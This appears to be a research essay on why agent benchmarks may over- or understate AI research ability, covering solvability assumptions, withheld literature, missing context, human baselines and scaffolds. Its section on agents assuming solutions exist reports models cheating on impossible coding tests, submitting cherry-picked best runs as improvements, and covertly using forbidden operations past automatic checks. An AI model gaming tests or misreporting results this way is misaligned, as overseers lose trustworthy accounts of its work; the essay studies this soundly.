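GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer agents can make use of much more time. The nine-hour plateau seen in one agent in early 2026 may therefore not apply to its successors. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra disproved an open mathematical conjecture twice, once after 27 hours and once after 84. A program could check those proofs, though, so Astra never had to judge for itself whether it had succeeded.

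### Why long tests are rare

According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the 228 tasks METR uses to measure time horizons take a skilled person 16 hours or more. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If agents did much worse on projects that ran into a second or third day, five tasks would be too few to show it clearly.

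The human completion times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, 31 tasks were at least eight hours long, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post from April, asks why METR has not simply added tasks of 16 hours to five days. One reply points out that the existing, incomplete set of human baselines took several researcher-years, and that most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained. Long tasks are therefore scarce, and if test makers keep only the ones they can specify completely, those tasks will be unlike most long projects.

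MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, may be an example. Epoch, quoted in the post, found that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which Epoch believes would take an engineer weeks. The goal was clear because the new program had to do what the original did. Opus 4.6 could evidently complete weeks' worth of human work under those conditions, so the length of a project may matter less than how many decisions are left open at the start.

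### When a researcher should stop

The most basic of those decisions is whether to continue at all. Suppose that each attempt at a problem finds a solution with probability 0.2 if there is one, and that a researcher is initially 50% confident that there is. If a solution exists, five failures in a row have a probability of 0.8^5, or 0.328. If none exists, five failures are certain. By Bayes' rule, the researcher's confidence after five failures is

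(0.5 × 0.328) / (0.5 × 0.328 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.247

or about 25%. Someone who knows that a solution exists is still at 100%. Their sixth attempt has a 20% chance of success, whereas the researcher has to put it at just under 5%.

If a solution is worth twenty times the cost of an attempt, an attempt is worth making when its chance of success is at least 5%. The researcher should therefore stop after the fifth failure, while the person with the guarantee should continue. The following comparison of the two policies assumes a budget of twenty attempts.

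| | Stop after 5 failures | Continue for up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, if all have a solution | 67% | 99% |
| Problems solved, if half have a solution | 34% | 49% |
| Attempts used per problem, if half have a solution | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| Value minus cost per problem, in attempts, if half have a solution | +2.5 | −2.6 |

An agent that never gives up gets the best score on a test where every task has a solution. But half the research problems in this example have no solution, and the agent would waste more effort on those than its successes are worth.

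An agent that persists on tests and stops sensibly in research would solve 99% of the test problems and 34% of the research problems, so the test would overestimate its research ability by a factor of 2.9. Half the research problems have no solution, which accounts for a factor of two. The agent's greater persistence on the test accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

The example assumes that the researcher knows how hard an existing solution is to find. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) analyses the more realistic case in which a failure may mean that the approach is wrong or that the whole problem is hard. Each failure then also makes untried approaches look less promising. Suppose that an existing solution is equally likely to be easy to find, with a 20% chance per attempt, or hard, with a 2% chance. Now even the researcher with the guarantee should give up after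 eight failures, while the researcher without it should give up after the first.

### Do agents assume that a solution exists?

An agent can benefit from the guarantee even if the test maker doesn't mention it. The instructions in ResearchGym contain the baseline scores and a results table with blanks for the agent's own method, which strongly suggests that a better method exists. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program checks probably strengthens the expectation that a solution exists, because a model that gives up earns no reward.

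Developers can also produce the same behaviour with an instruction. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives the prompt for a theorem prover called h1, which includes an instruction to treat every target as solvable, even famous open conjectures. The paper cites George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he arrived late to class and mistook them for homework. With such a prompt, an agent may be as persistent on an open problem as on a test, so the factor of 1.5 in the example above could disappear, but the factor of two would remain.

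Experiments with unsolvable tasks suggest that models often assume a task can be solved. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) includes school-level problems altered so that they have no solution. Without special prompting, no model recognised this in more than 15% of cases. OpenAI's o1 rose from about 14% to 41% when the prompt included an extra instruction and an example of another problem without a solution. All the models it tested are now old. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks for which the agent lacked an essential tool, and describes agents that keep reasoning and calling tools after success has become impossible.

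Some agents produce a false success instead. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the coding tasks are impossible, so an agent can pass the tests only by cheating. Frontier models often cheated, and the stronger ones generally did so more. In machine learning research, results vary from run to run, so an agent that finds no real improvement can still submit a better score, and this can look much less like cheating. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an evaluation, InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed this selection.

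There is also evidence in the other direction. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (2026), a model working on an open problem stated that its proof was incomplete, though this was one model on one problem. Some people who worked with Kirgis and colleagues thought the agents in their open-ended projects had settled on a negative result too early.

Researchers have begun to test this judgment directly. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a task in which the agent reads the logs of several experiments and must recognise that the work is making no progress and recommend ending it. This is easier than noticing the same thing in the middle of one's own project. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) includes 270 impossible coding requests and 91 solvable ones that differ from them as little as possible, so that a model can't do well by refusing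 everything.

None of these experiments measures how much the guarantee raises scores. Measuring that would require giving two groups of agents the same solvable tasks and telling only one group that solutions exist.

### Known answers and open problems in mathematics

Mathematics allows a rougher comparison, because one model has attempted both kinds of problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It solved two of 68 open problems, or 3%, in a test that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

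The open problems come from a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that Bloom, who runs the website, picked them from 652 unsolved problems for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Four other leading models solved none of the problems.

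Astra's score on the known problems is 33 times as high, but the guarantee can explain very little of that, because Astra's failures did not come from giving up. The scaffold kept it working until it had a proof or reached a limit, and all 66 attempts that Epoch counted as failures used up the budget. They went over it because Epoch had assumed too low a price for the model. One produced a valid disproof, which Epoch did not count because it had cost $405. The others ended without a proof after spending $545 to $572 each.

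Missing solutions cannot account for much either. A model may prove or disprove a conjecture, so every problem has an answer in principle, unless Lean's axioms cannot settle it. Epoch's other set of open problems lacks this guarantee because it requires finding objects that may not exist, and Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of those problems are unsolvable. Even if 40% are unsolvable, an agent that solved all the others would score 60%, so missing solutions could lower its score by a factor of 1.7 at most.

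Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October, many of them through a large release of proofs by OpenAI. So at least 15 of the 66 problems that Astra did not solve within Epoch's budget had a known solution by then.

The main reason for the gap is probably that the open problems are much harder. Mathematicians have studied most of them extensively over several decades, and Bloom set no upper limit on their difficulty. A problem with a known answer is one that somebody was able to solve, so a test maker who guarantees a known solution also rules out the hardest problems. This makes it hard, even in theory, to study the guarantee separately from difficulty.

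Requiring a complete proof in Lean lowers the score on the open Erdős problems further, whereas Tier 4 requires only the right answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem. The written proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

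The budget mattered too, but less. The $405 disproof and further attempts, many with more money or a different setup, brought Astra's total from two solved problems to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

The second round of First Proof is an intermediate case. Its problems were unpublished, but their authors had a short proof of each. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. That is far above 3%, but it combines the results of four systems, and human referees graded proofs written in ordinary language.

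An announcement by OpenAI comes closer to isolating how much it helps to know that a problem is solvable. In the summer, OpenAI published Astra's solutions to ten open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by thezvi, relays a claim that two other models, Sol and Fable, then proved one of the results in ordinary chat sessions. Perhaps nobody had asked them to try before the announcement drew attention to these problems. The announcement also singled out problems that a model could solve, which are probably easier than the ones that remain open.

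## Withheld literature and prior knowledge

A researcher who took on the fifty-changes task would probably start by reading. Nobody has published work on that exact rule, but there are papers on training a network one layer at a time, some with downloadable code. The agent has no web access, so it must rely on what it remembers. If it fails but would have succeeded with those papers, the score underestimates what it could do in a real project.

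Measures against contamination can take away three kinds of knowledge.

| Knowledge | Example in the fifty-changes task | How test makers remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources to look up | Papers and code on training one layer at a time | Switch off the web |
| Memory of general methods | Knowing that a network can learn one layer at a time | Choose a task that few known methods fit |
| Memory of the specific answer | Knowing the test maker's own solution | Keep the solution private |

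Of these, only memory of the specific answer is contamination. Banning web access stops the agent from finding that answer during the test, but it also blocks everything else a researcher would read.

### What a model loses when no literature applies

Breadth of knowledge is one of a language model's main advantages over a person. A researcher knows a few areas well, while a model has been trained on papers from every area and may recall a method from a distant field. In this example with invented numbers, the agent is better than the researcher at applying published methods but worse at finding new ones.

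| | Share of real problems | Agent solves | Researcher solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published method works | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Only a new method works | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| All problems | 100% | 46% | 38% |

If a test includes only problems that need a new method, the agent solves 10% and the researcher 20%. The test understates the agent's overall success rate by 36 points and ranks the agent below the researcher, even though the agent does better overall. Real tests are less extreme, because known techniques can solve many invented problems. But giving the agent web access during the test would not correct the understatement, because it comes from the choice of problems.

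### The same tasks with and without the web

The best recent evidence on web access comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks. Six are in machine learning, such as teaching a small language model chess tactics. The agent earns a reward of up to 1 on each task, where 1 is usually an estimate of the best attainable result.

Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, attempted every task eight times with web access and eight times without. Web access was limited to a snapshot from 1 October 2026, before the tasks were public, so it should not have contained their solutions. The average reward was 0.003 higher with access (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.018).

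However, the agents used the web in only 13% of the runs where it was available. If access made no difference to the other runs, the effect on the runs that used the web was about 0.003 / 0.13, or 0.02, and the top of the interval corresponds to 0.018 / 0.13, or 0.14. This comparison alone therefore doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from searching.

Cole and colleagues then told Opus 5.5 and Sol to research prior work before writing any code. On five tasks, the agents searched the web in 79 of 80 runs. A control group received the same instruction but had no web access, so it had to rely on memory and the files provided. The difference in reward between the two groups was 0.000, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.035. A large benefit from web access is therefore unlikely, at least for these two models on these five tasks.

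The agents seem to have already known most of what they found online. Of 180 ideas from the web that ended up in an agent's final work, 132 also appeared in the same model's offline runs. Searches mostly supplied details such as the exact form of a command. In one run, Opus 5.5 had already planned a faster GPU program when it looked up the syntax of an instruction, and it had a faster working version nine minutes later. But three runs lost at least two hours to ideas from the web that the agent later abandoned.

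Web access is less useful to agents on this benchmark than it would be to a researcher, for two reasons. First, the agents could read pages but could not download packages, code, data or models. Second, Cole and colleagues accepted a task only if adapting published work still left substantial engineering to do, so a problem that a good search would have solved was unlikely to be included. When possible, they ran the closest public tools on a task, and none scored above 0.259.

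Contamination-proof tasks are similarly selected so that their answers are hard to look up, so a web ban probably does little to lower current agents' performance on them too. The effect may grow as a model ages. The five models came out between August and October 2026, so the snapshot probably contained little that was published too late for their training. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents access to the open web, so a lack of sources cannot explain the agents' failure at open-ended projects.

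Supplied knowledge may help much more when the model's memory is a poor guide. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Luna had to write computer-checkable proofs about 31 programs. Each program appeared under the ordinary rules for what a program means and under two altered sets, called renamed and swapped. The agent worked with or without a kit of guidance.

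| Rules | Accepted without the kit | Accepted with the kit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% | 90% |
| Renamed | 73% | 88% |
| Swapped | 59% | 74% |

The kit added 3 points under the ordinary rules and 15 under each altered set. The agent had less room to improve under the ordinary rules, which explains part of the difference. But the kit also removed a smaller share of the failures there, about a quarter, compared with more than half under the renamed rules and 37% under the swapped ones. An unusual rule in a machine learning research task may similarly make some of what a model remembers useless or misleading, though this evidence comes from proofs about programs.

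### Graded hints about known improvements

Test makers can also vary what the agent knows by giving it information directly. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from a public competition to train a small language model, GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible. By May 2025, a series of records had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. In each of 19 tasks, the agent starts with the program behind one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the share of the speed-up it recovers, so if the old record is ten minutes and the new one eight, an agent that reaches nine minutes scores 50%.

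The agent gets either no hint or a description of the changes that led to the next record. The description can be pseudocode (a simplified outline of the program), a plain text summary, a miniature paper, or a combination. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. With hints, the averages over the five search methods Zhao and colleagues tried were as follows.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
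|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 41% | 13% | 19% | 13% |
| Text | 20% | 7% | 16% | 9% |
| Miniature paper | 16% | 13% | 18% | 18% |
| Pseudocode and text | 33% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| All three | 36% | 34% | 20% | 23% |

Pseudocode at least doubled o3-mini's score, but with the text hint or the miniature paper it scored 20% or less. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes that broke the program. Even with all three hints, no model achieved much more than a third of the speed-up on average, so most of the shortfall came from turning a known idea into working code.

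All four models date from early 2025, and newer ones are much better at programming. The test is also not contamination-proof, because the records were public. The models may have been trained on some of them, but if so, it did not help them much.

Even the agents without hints received a program containing all the earlier improvements, which seems to have helped more than any description. When o3-mini had all the hints but had to build on its own code from one record to the next, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human program instead, it recovered about 60% of the second.

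NanoGPT-Bench, a later benchmark built on the same competition, measures how much of five months of human progress an agent can recover with a fixed amount of computing power. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, the better of two models, recovered 9.3%, according to the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026). Five months of work by a whole community is a much harder target than one record, so this figure does not show that agents have failed to improve.

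### Supplied ideas in machine learning competitions

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven competitions from machine learning conferences held between 2022 and 2024. On its scale, 0 is the organisers' baseline and 100 is the best human solution. It reports the best of eight attempts, most with a five-hour limit. The best agent, which used Google's experimental gemini-exp-1206 model from December 2024, closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the best human solution.

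Two thirds of that score came from one rainfall prediction competition, where the agent closed 43% of the gap. On the other six competitions, it averaged 3.7%. GPT-4o did even better on rainfall, at 47.5%, and Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because similar solutions, based on a well-known type of network, are easy to find online. If so, the models did best where they could recall a general method that suited the problem.

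GPT-4o also attempted the competitions with human ideas, taken from papers and the reports of top competitors, and with ideas from an AI system that reads the literature and proposes methods. On average, the human ideas lowered the score and the AI ideas raised it. But a single competition could change the order, as the averages below show. A negative score is worse than the baseline.

| Competitions included | GPT-4o alone | With human ideas | With AI ideas |
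|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 5.4 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Without rainfall | −1.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Without rainfall and machine unlearning | 1.7 | 1.1 | −0.3 |

These averages are too unstable to show whether ideas help. Zhang and colleagues found a clearer effect when they counted how often at least one of several attempts closed 5% or more of the gap. Good ideas raised that rate, and human ideas raised it more than AI ones. But a better idea helps little if the agent can't get it to run, and the agent built on gemini-exp-1206 fixed only 17% of the errors that occurred when it ran its code.

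*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 agents on extensions of published AI research, using tasks designed to be robust to contamination. The best agent succeeded about 33% of the time. With human-written hints, the best result was still below 44%.

### Did the hint supply knowledge or do the research?

A large gain from a hint may show that the agent lacked knowledge a researcher would have had, or that the hint revealed what the agent was supposed to find out through research. Suppose twenty published techniques might help with the fifty-changes task, but only one does, and nobody can tell in advance which. Each takes an hour to test, and an agent has time to test eight.

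| What the agent has | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Its memory of four of the techniques | 20% |
| A list of all twenty | 40% |
| A hint that names the right one | 100% |

The list, which a researcher could have compiled from the literature, adds 20 points. The hint adds another 60 by removing the need to find out which technique works. An evaluator who compared only the first and last rows would attribute all 80 points to missing knowledge and overstate the deflation by a factor of four.

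An agent that remembers ten of the techniques also succeeds 40% of the time, because it can only test eight, so having the list doesn't raise its success rate. This may partly explain why web access made so little difference in OWE-Bench, where the agents already knew most of the ideas they found.

The speedrunning records include both cases. One record came from the invention of Muon, a new rule for updating a network's weights. An agent given a hint that describes Muon no longer has to invent it. Another record used FlexAttention, an existing software module that competitors could read about in a blog post, so it was fair to give agents the content of that post. The two models tested could not make use of it. When Zhao and colleagues supplied it, the share of the speed-up recovered fell from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1.

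If a hint contains everything relevant in the literature and the agent can follow it, the missing literature lowered the agent's score by no more than the hint raised it. Under those assumptions, missing knowledge lowered the best RExBench score by less than about 11 points. This upper limit is less informative for the weaker agents in the speedrunning tasks, because hints often confused them.

### What a fair comparison would supply

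A fair test would give the agent what a researcher could have had on the day the project began: the existing literature, public code and packages, and the strongest known method in working form, which Lyu and colleagues already provide in MLS-Bench. It would leave out the solution and any indication of which published idea leads to it. The agent should also be told to read the literature first, since the OWE-Bench agents rarely searched without such an instruction.

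Supplying the literature without revealing the answer is difficult. Cole and colleagues had a model forecast the outcomes of 150 settled questions from Polymarket, a betting market. With their snapshot of the web, the model did about as well as the market prices at the time. When they only filtered pages by publication date, it beat the market, because pages with an early date can contain text added later. Even with the snapshot, 3 of 300 searches for research papers returned material that was too recent or had no clear date.

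The people who provide the human baseline need the same access to the literature as the agents. If only the people may search it, the comparison favours them. If nobody may search, it probably favours the agents, because a model retains much of the literature from training and so loses less than a person does. A web ban can therefore lower an agent's score while raising it relative to the human baseline.

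## Unfamiliar setups, missing context and human baselines

The rule in the fifty-changes task makes published solutions useless, but it also makes some of an agent's best habits useless. Ordinary training moves a model's weights in many tiny steps. If each change moves a weight by at most 0.001, the weight can move by up to 5 over 5,000 changes but only by 0.05 over fifty. An agent that keeps its usual step size therefore ends up with a model that has barely learned. This failure is weak evidence about the agent's ability in ordinary research, where taking small steps is a good habit.

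The same task also omits many ordinary difficulties. The model is so small that a training run might take five minutes, so the agent could do 96 runs in eight hours. If the first run shows that the steps are too small, the agent can fix this in the second. The starting code is one short program, whereas a real project may contain years of old code where changing one file breaks another.

### Odd rules and invented machines

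*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the original version of METR's time-horizon paper, describes an RE-Bench task in which the agent has to build a text-prediction model that doesn't use division or exponentiation. The standard design of a language model needs both to decide how much weight to give each earlier word, so the agent can't use the most familiar design. But the rule can also raise scores, because agents sometimes used the forbidden operations indirectly, in ways that an automatic check could not detect. Kwa and colleagues say that this did not meaningfully affect their results.

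Other test makers alter a familiar problem instead of inventing one. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, describes a task based on MD5, an old method for computing a short fingerprint of a file. The agent has to find two inputs with the same fingerprint under a modified version of the method. Broad knowledge helps because attacks on the original method have been published, but the agent must still work out which one to use and how to adapt it.

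Some evidence suggests that unfamiliar rules make tasks harder for models. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote proofs about programs without guidance, swapping the rules lowered its success rate by 27 points, but it still solved most of the problems.

Unfamiliarity hurt Claude less on a hiring test that Hume designed for Anthropic, in which applicants speed up code for an invented, simulated chip. Over 1,000 candidates have completed it, according to Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* reports that earlier Claude models outperformed more than half of the applicants, and that Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best of them within the two-hour limit. The chip was presumably new to the applicants too, so they had the same disadvantage as Claude.

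Anthropic then switched to a test with unusual constraints inspired by programming puzzles, which suggests that odd constraints can lower a model's performance more than a person's. However, Anthropic wanted a test on which applicants could still beat Claude, so it had a reason to pick constraints that Claude handles badly. Kwa and colleagues warn that many benchmarks have this bias, because their makers select tasks on which current models do poorly compared with people.

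### What a resident researcher knows

Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, a maintainer fixing a bug may guess its cause from earlier bugs in the same program, know which file to open, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick repair or a thorough one. A researcher a year into a project knows which experiments failed and which dataset has faulty labels, and may never have written this down.

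Test makers usually leave this knowledge out, which can lower an agent's score. But agents don't always use the context they are given. Kwa and colleagues describe agents that were directed to a program's manual but guessed how to use the program, and opened the manual only after an error. Those models are old, but the newer ones Lin and colleagues tested still missed many requirements that came from earlier decisions in a project.

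Missing context also affects the people who provide the human baseline. An agent's result looks better against a baseline from someone who has never seen the project than against one from someone who works on it every day. METR measured this difference on its own code.

### Contractors and maintainers

For the March 2025 paper, METR made six tasks from five issues in an internal repository by splitting one issue in two. The solutions were not public. Three models attempted each task several times, and outside contractors from METR's usual pool of skilled professionals attempted some of the tasks. METR graded all the work as proposed changes to the repository, where a score of 1 meant ready to merge. Four of the tasks have times for both a contractor and a maintainer.

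| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's grade | Best model's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that stops with an error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Add a missing reweighting step to a statistical analysis | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second half of the issue that METR split (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 | 1 |
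| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

METR summarises the ratios as 5 to 18. The ratio of 5.7 on the reweighting task understates the gap, because the contractor spent almost two hours and still scored only 0.25.

The models' results were much closer to what METR would have predicted from the contractors' times than from the maintainers' times. Writing the comments was the simplest task for the maintainers, who needed less than five minutes, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts. The contractors struggled because they often did not know the tools, and one had to ask what bootstrapping was, whereas the models knew the tools but seemed to have trouble with the wider context of the codebase.

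Context also helped people judge the work. Different maintainers' grades for the same solutions had correlations of 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors' grades. Maintainers also graded each solution in less than half the time contractors took.

The experiment is very small. Three of the four maintainer times are five minutes, and if the first had been eight minutes, its ratio would fall from 16 to 10. The models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, are long out of date. But the comparison between the two groups of people does not depend on the models, and a gap this large is unlikely to be a timing error.

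### Whose hours count

Time horizons measure a task's length in human working time, so they depend on whom the evaluators time. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a newcomer ten hours and a maintainer one hour, its 50% time horizon is ten hours when the evaluators time newcomers and one hour when they time maintainers. If horizons double every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues estimated for 2019 to 2025, this tenfold difference equals 3.3 doublings, or 23 months of progress.

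The agent in this example also had no context. Suppose that giving it the project's notes and old discussions doubles the length of the tasks it can complete. It can read this material in minutes, while a newcomer would need days.

| | Horizon in newcomers' hours | Horizon in maintainers' hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the notes | 10 | 1 |
| Agent with the notes | 20 | 2 |

A test that withholds the notes and times newcomers gives a result of ten hours. If a laboratory would supply the notes and wants to know how much of its maintainers' work the agent could take over, the relevant figure is two hours. The test overestimates the agent by a factor of five for that purpose, even though withholding the notes halved the agent's result. For a company that would otherwise hire a newcomer, the relevant figure is 20 hours, so the test underestimates the agent by a factor of two.

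It is doubtful whether a ratio of ten would hold for tasks this long. On METR's four tasks, the contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, so the extra time was about 80 minutes whether the maintainer needed five minutes or twenty. This may be the time a newcomer needs to learn the code, which they would spend only once per project. In that case, a maintainer would need more than eight and a half hours for a newcomer's ten-hour task, and the two horizons would be almost the same. Four tasks are too few to settle this. In research, a newcomer probably needs much more than 80 minutes at the start, because it takes months to learn what a research group has already tried.

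METR tries to reduce the problem by choosing tasks that need little context. In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, tuesdaybornwhale objects that this makes the comparison fairer but less relevant, since most software development needs a lot of context. The critique proposes tasks with a realistic amount of context and human baselines from people who know that context. Rein's account of METR's aim gives the critique some support. He says METR wants to time people who would naturally do such tasks, and the person who would naturally repair a program is often its maintainer.

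That remedy is not available for an invented task, because nobody has worked on it before. Even an expert on training language models is new to the fifty-changes task. The comparison between the agent and the expert is fair, but in a real project the expert would have months of experience with the problem. Scores relative to people on invented tasks are therefore likely to overstate how well an agent could replace an established researcher.

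### Messy tasks and human timings

METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, written by one of the paper's main authors, lists context as one of several differences between METR's tasks and real work. The note describes the tasks as isolated, meaning that they require no prior knowledge of a codebase, and contrasts well-defined tasks with poorly defined ones and clean tasks with "messy" ones. All the tasks are also self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. It is therefore unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who works alone for three years, or only one who gets regular feedback from a manager.

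Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how messy their tasks were by checking each one for 16 properties, such as whether the situation was novel, whether a resource was limited and whether the work required real-time coordination. The tasks had 3.2 properties on average and never more than eight. Each additional property lowered success by roughly 8%, compared with what the task's length alone would predict. Writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15 of them. No task in the set was that messy, so the 8% estimate cannot simply be extended to research, but it suggests that cleaner tasks overestimate research ability. Agents improved at about the same rate on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones.

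The note also explains that METR estimates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts, which reduces the influence of very slow ones. An ordinary average would make the estimated task lengths about 25% longer and so lengthen agents' horizons. Counting failed attempts as evidence that a task is hard would also lengthen horizons, while timing top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would shorten them. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval reflects the choice of tasks and chance variation between attempts, but not the uncertainty about which people's times to use.

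Contractors also spend time looking up information that a model usually remembers. METR's staff watched 50 recordings of human attempts and found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a particular network connection. An expert who did not have to look it up would finish sooner, so this lookup time makes agents look better than they would against such an expert.

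When METR applied its method to the contractors themselves, their 50% time horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low because the pay rewarded guessing quickly or giving up early. An agent with a two-hour horizon would beat it without being better than a motivated professional.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and the agent's memory

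Unfamiliar tasks can also expose weaknesses in the scaffold. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. The test's makers tried to exclude prior knowledge by leaving out letters, numbers and recognisable objects, and by requiring each game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions put together.

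The score depends on how many moves the agent needs to complete each level:

level score = (moves in the human baseline / agent's moves)²

An agent that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25%, so this scale can make a slow but successful agent look weak. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The scoring rule explains only part of that result, because ARC Prize stops an agent after about five times the human number of moves, so every completed level scores at least 4%. Opus 4.6 therefore completed levels worth at most about an eighth of the total.

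Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard scaffold in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The same GPT-6 Astra page gives results for a second scaffold, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's context management |
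|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the second scaffold than with maximum effort on the first. The difference comes largely from what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this problem in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%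 to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the explanation.

Astra's two top scores are useful for different purposes. Developers deploy models with features like these, so 99.9% is the better guide to what Astra can do on such puzzles in practice, and the standard scaffold understates it by 37 points. The standard scaffold helps when comparing companies, because it gives every model the same interface. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, sees "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he calls this acceptable as long as they report the settings and the cost. Measuring progress over time also requires a common scaffold. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is a reasonable comparison, while a rise from 0.50% to 99.9% would combine better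 models with a better scaffold.

A scaffold can also inflate scores if its makers build their own understanding of the task into it. One handcrafted scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on the public games for a scaffold with as much human intelligence built in as possible. Such scores largely reflect what the scaffold's makers understood. Keeping a model's own reasoning doesn't inflate scores this way, because it gives the model no information about the games.

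"Human level" is as ambiguous here as in METR's repository. ARC Prize states that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Astra, on the scaffold with context management, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median number of moves among players who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who failed.

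The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 differ from machine learning research because each game contains all the information needed to solve it, follows fixed rules and responds at once to every move. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games demand the same novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as real tasks, but ARC Prize also says that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Astra's result is good evidence that unfamiliar rules alone no longer stop the best agents when feedback is fast and exact. It does not show how agents handle missing context, because the puzzles have no project history.

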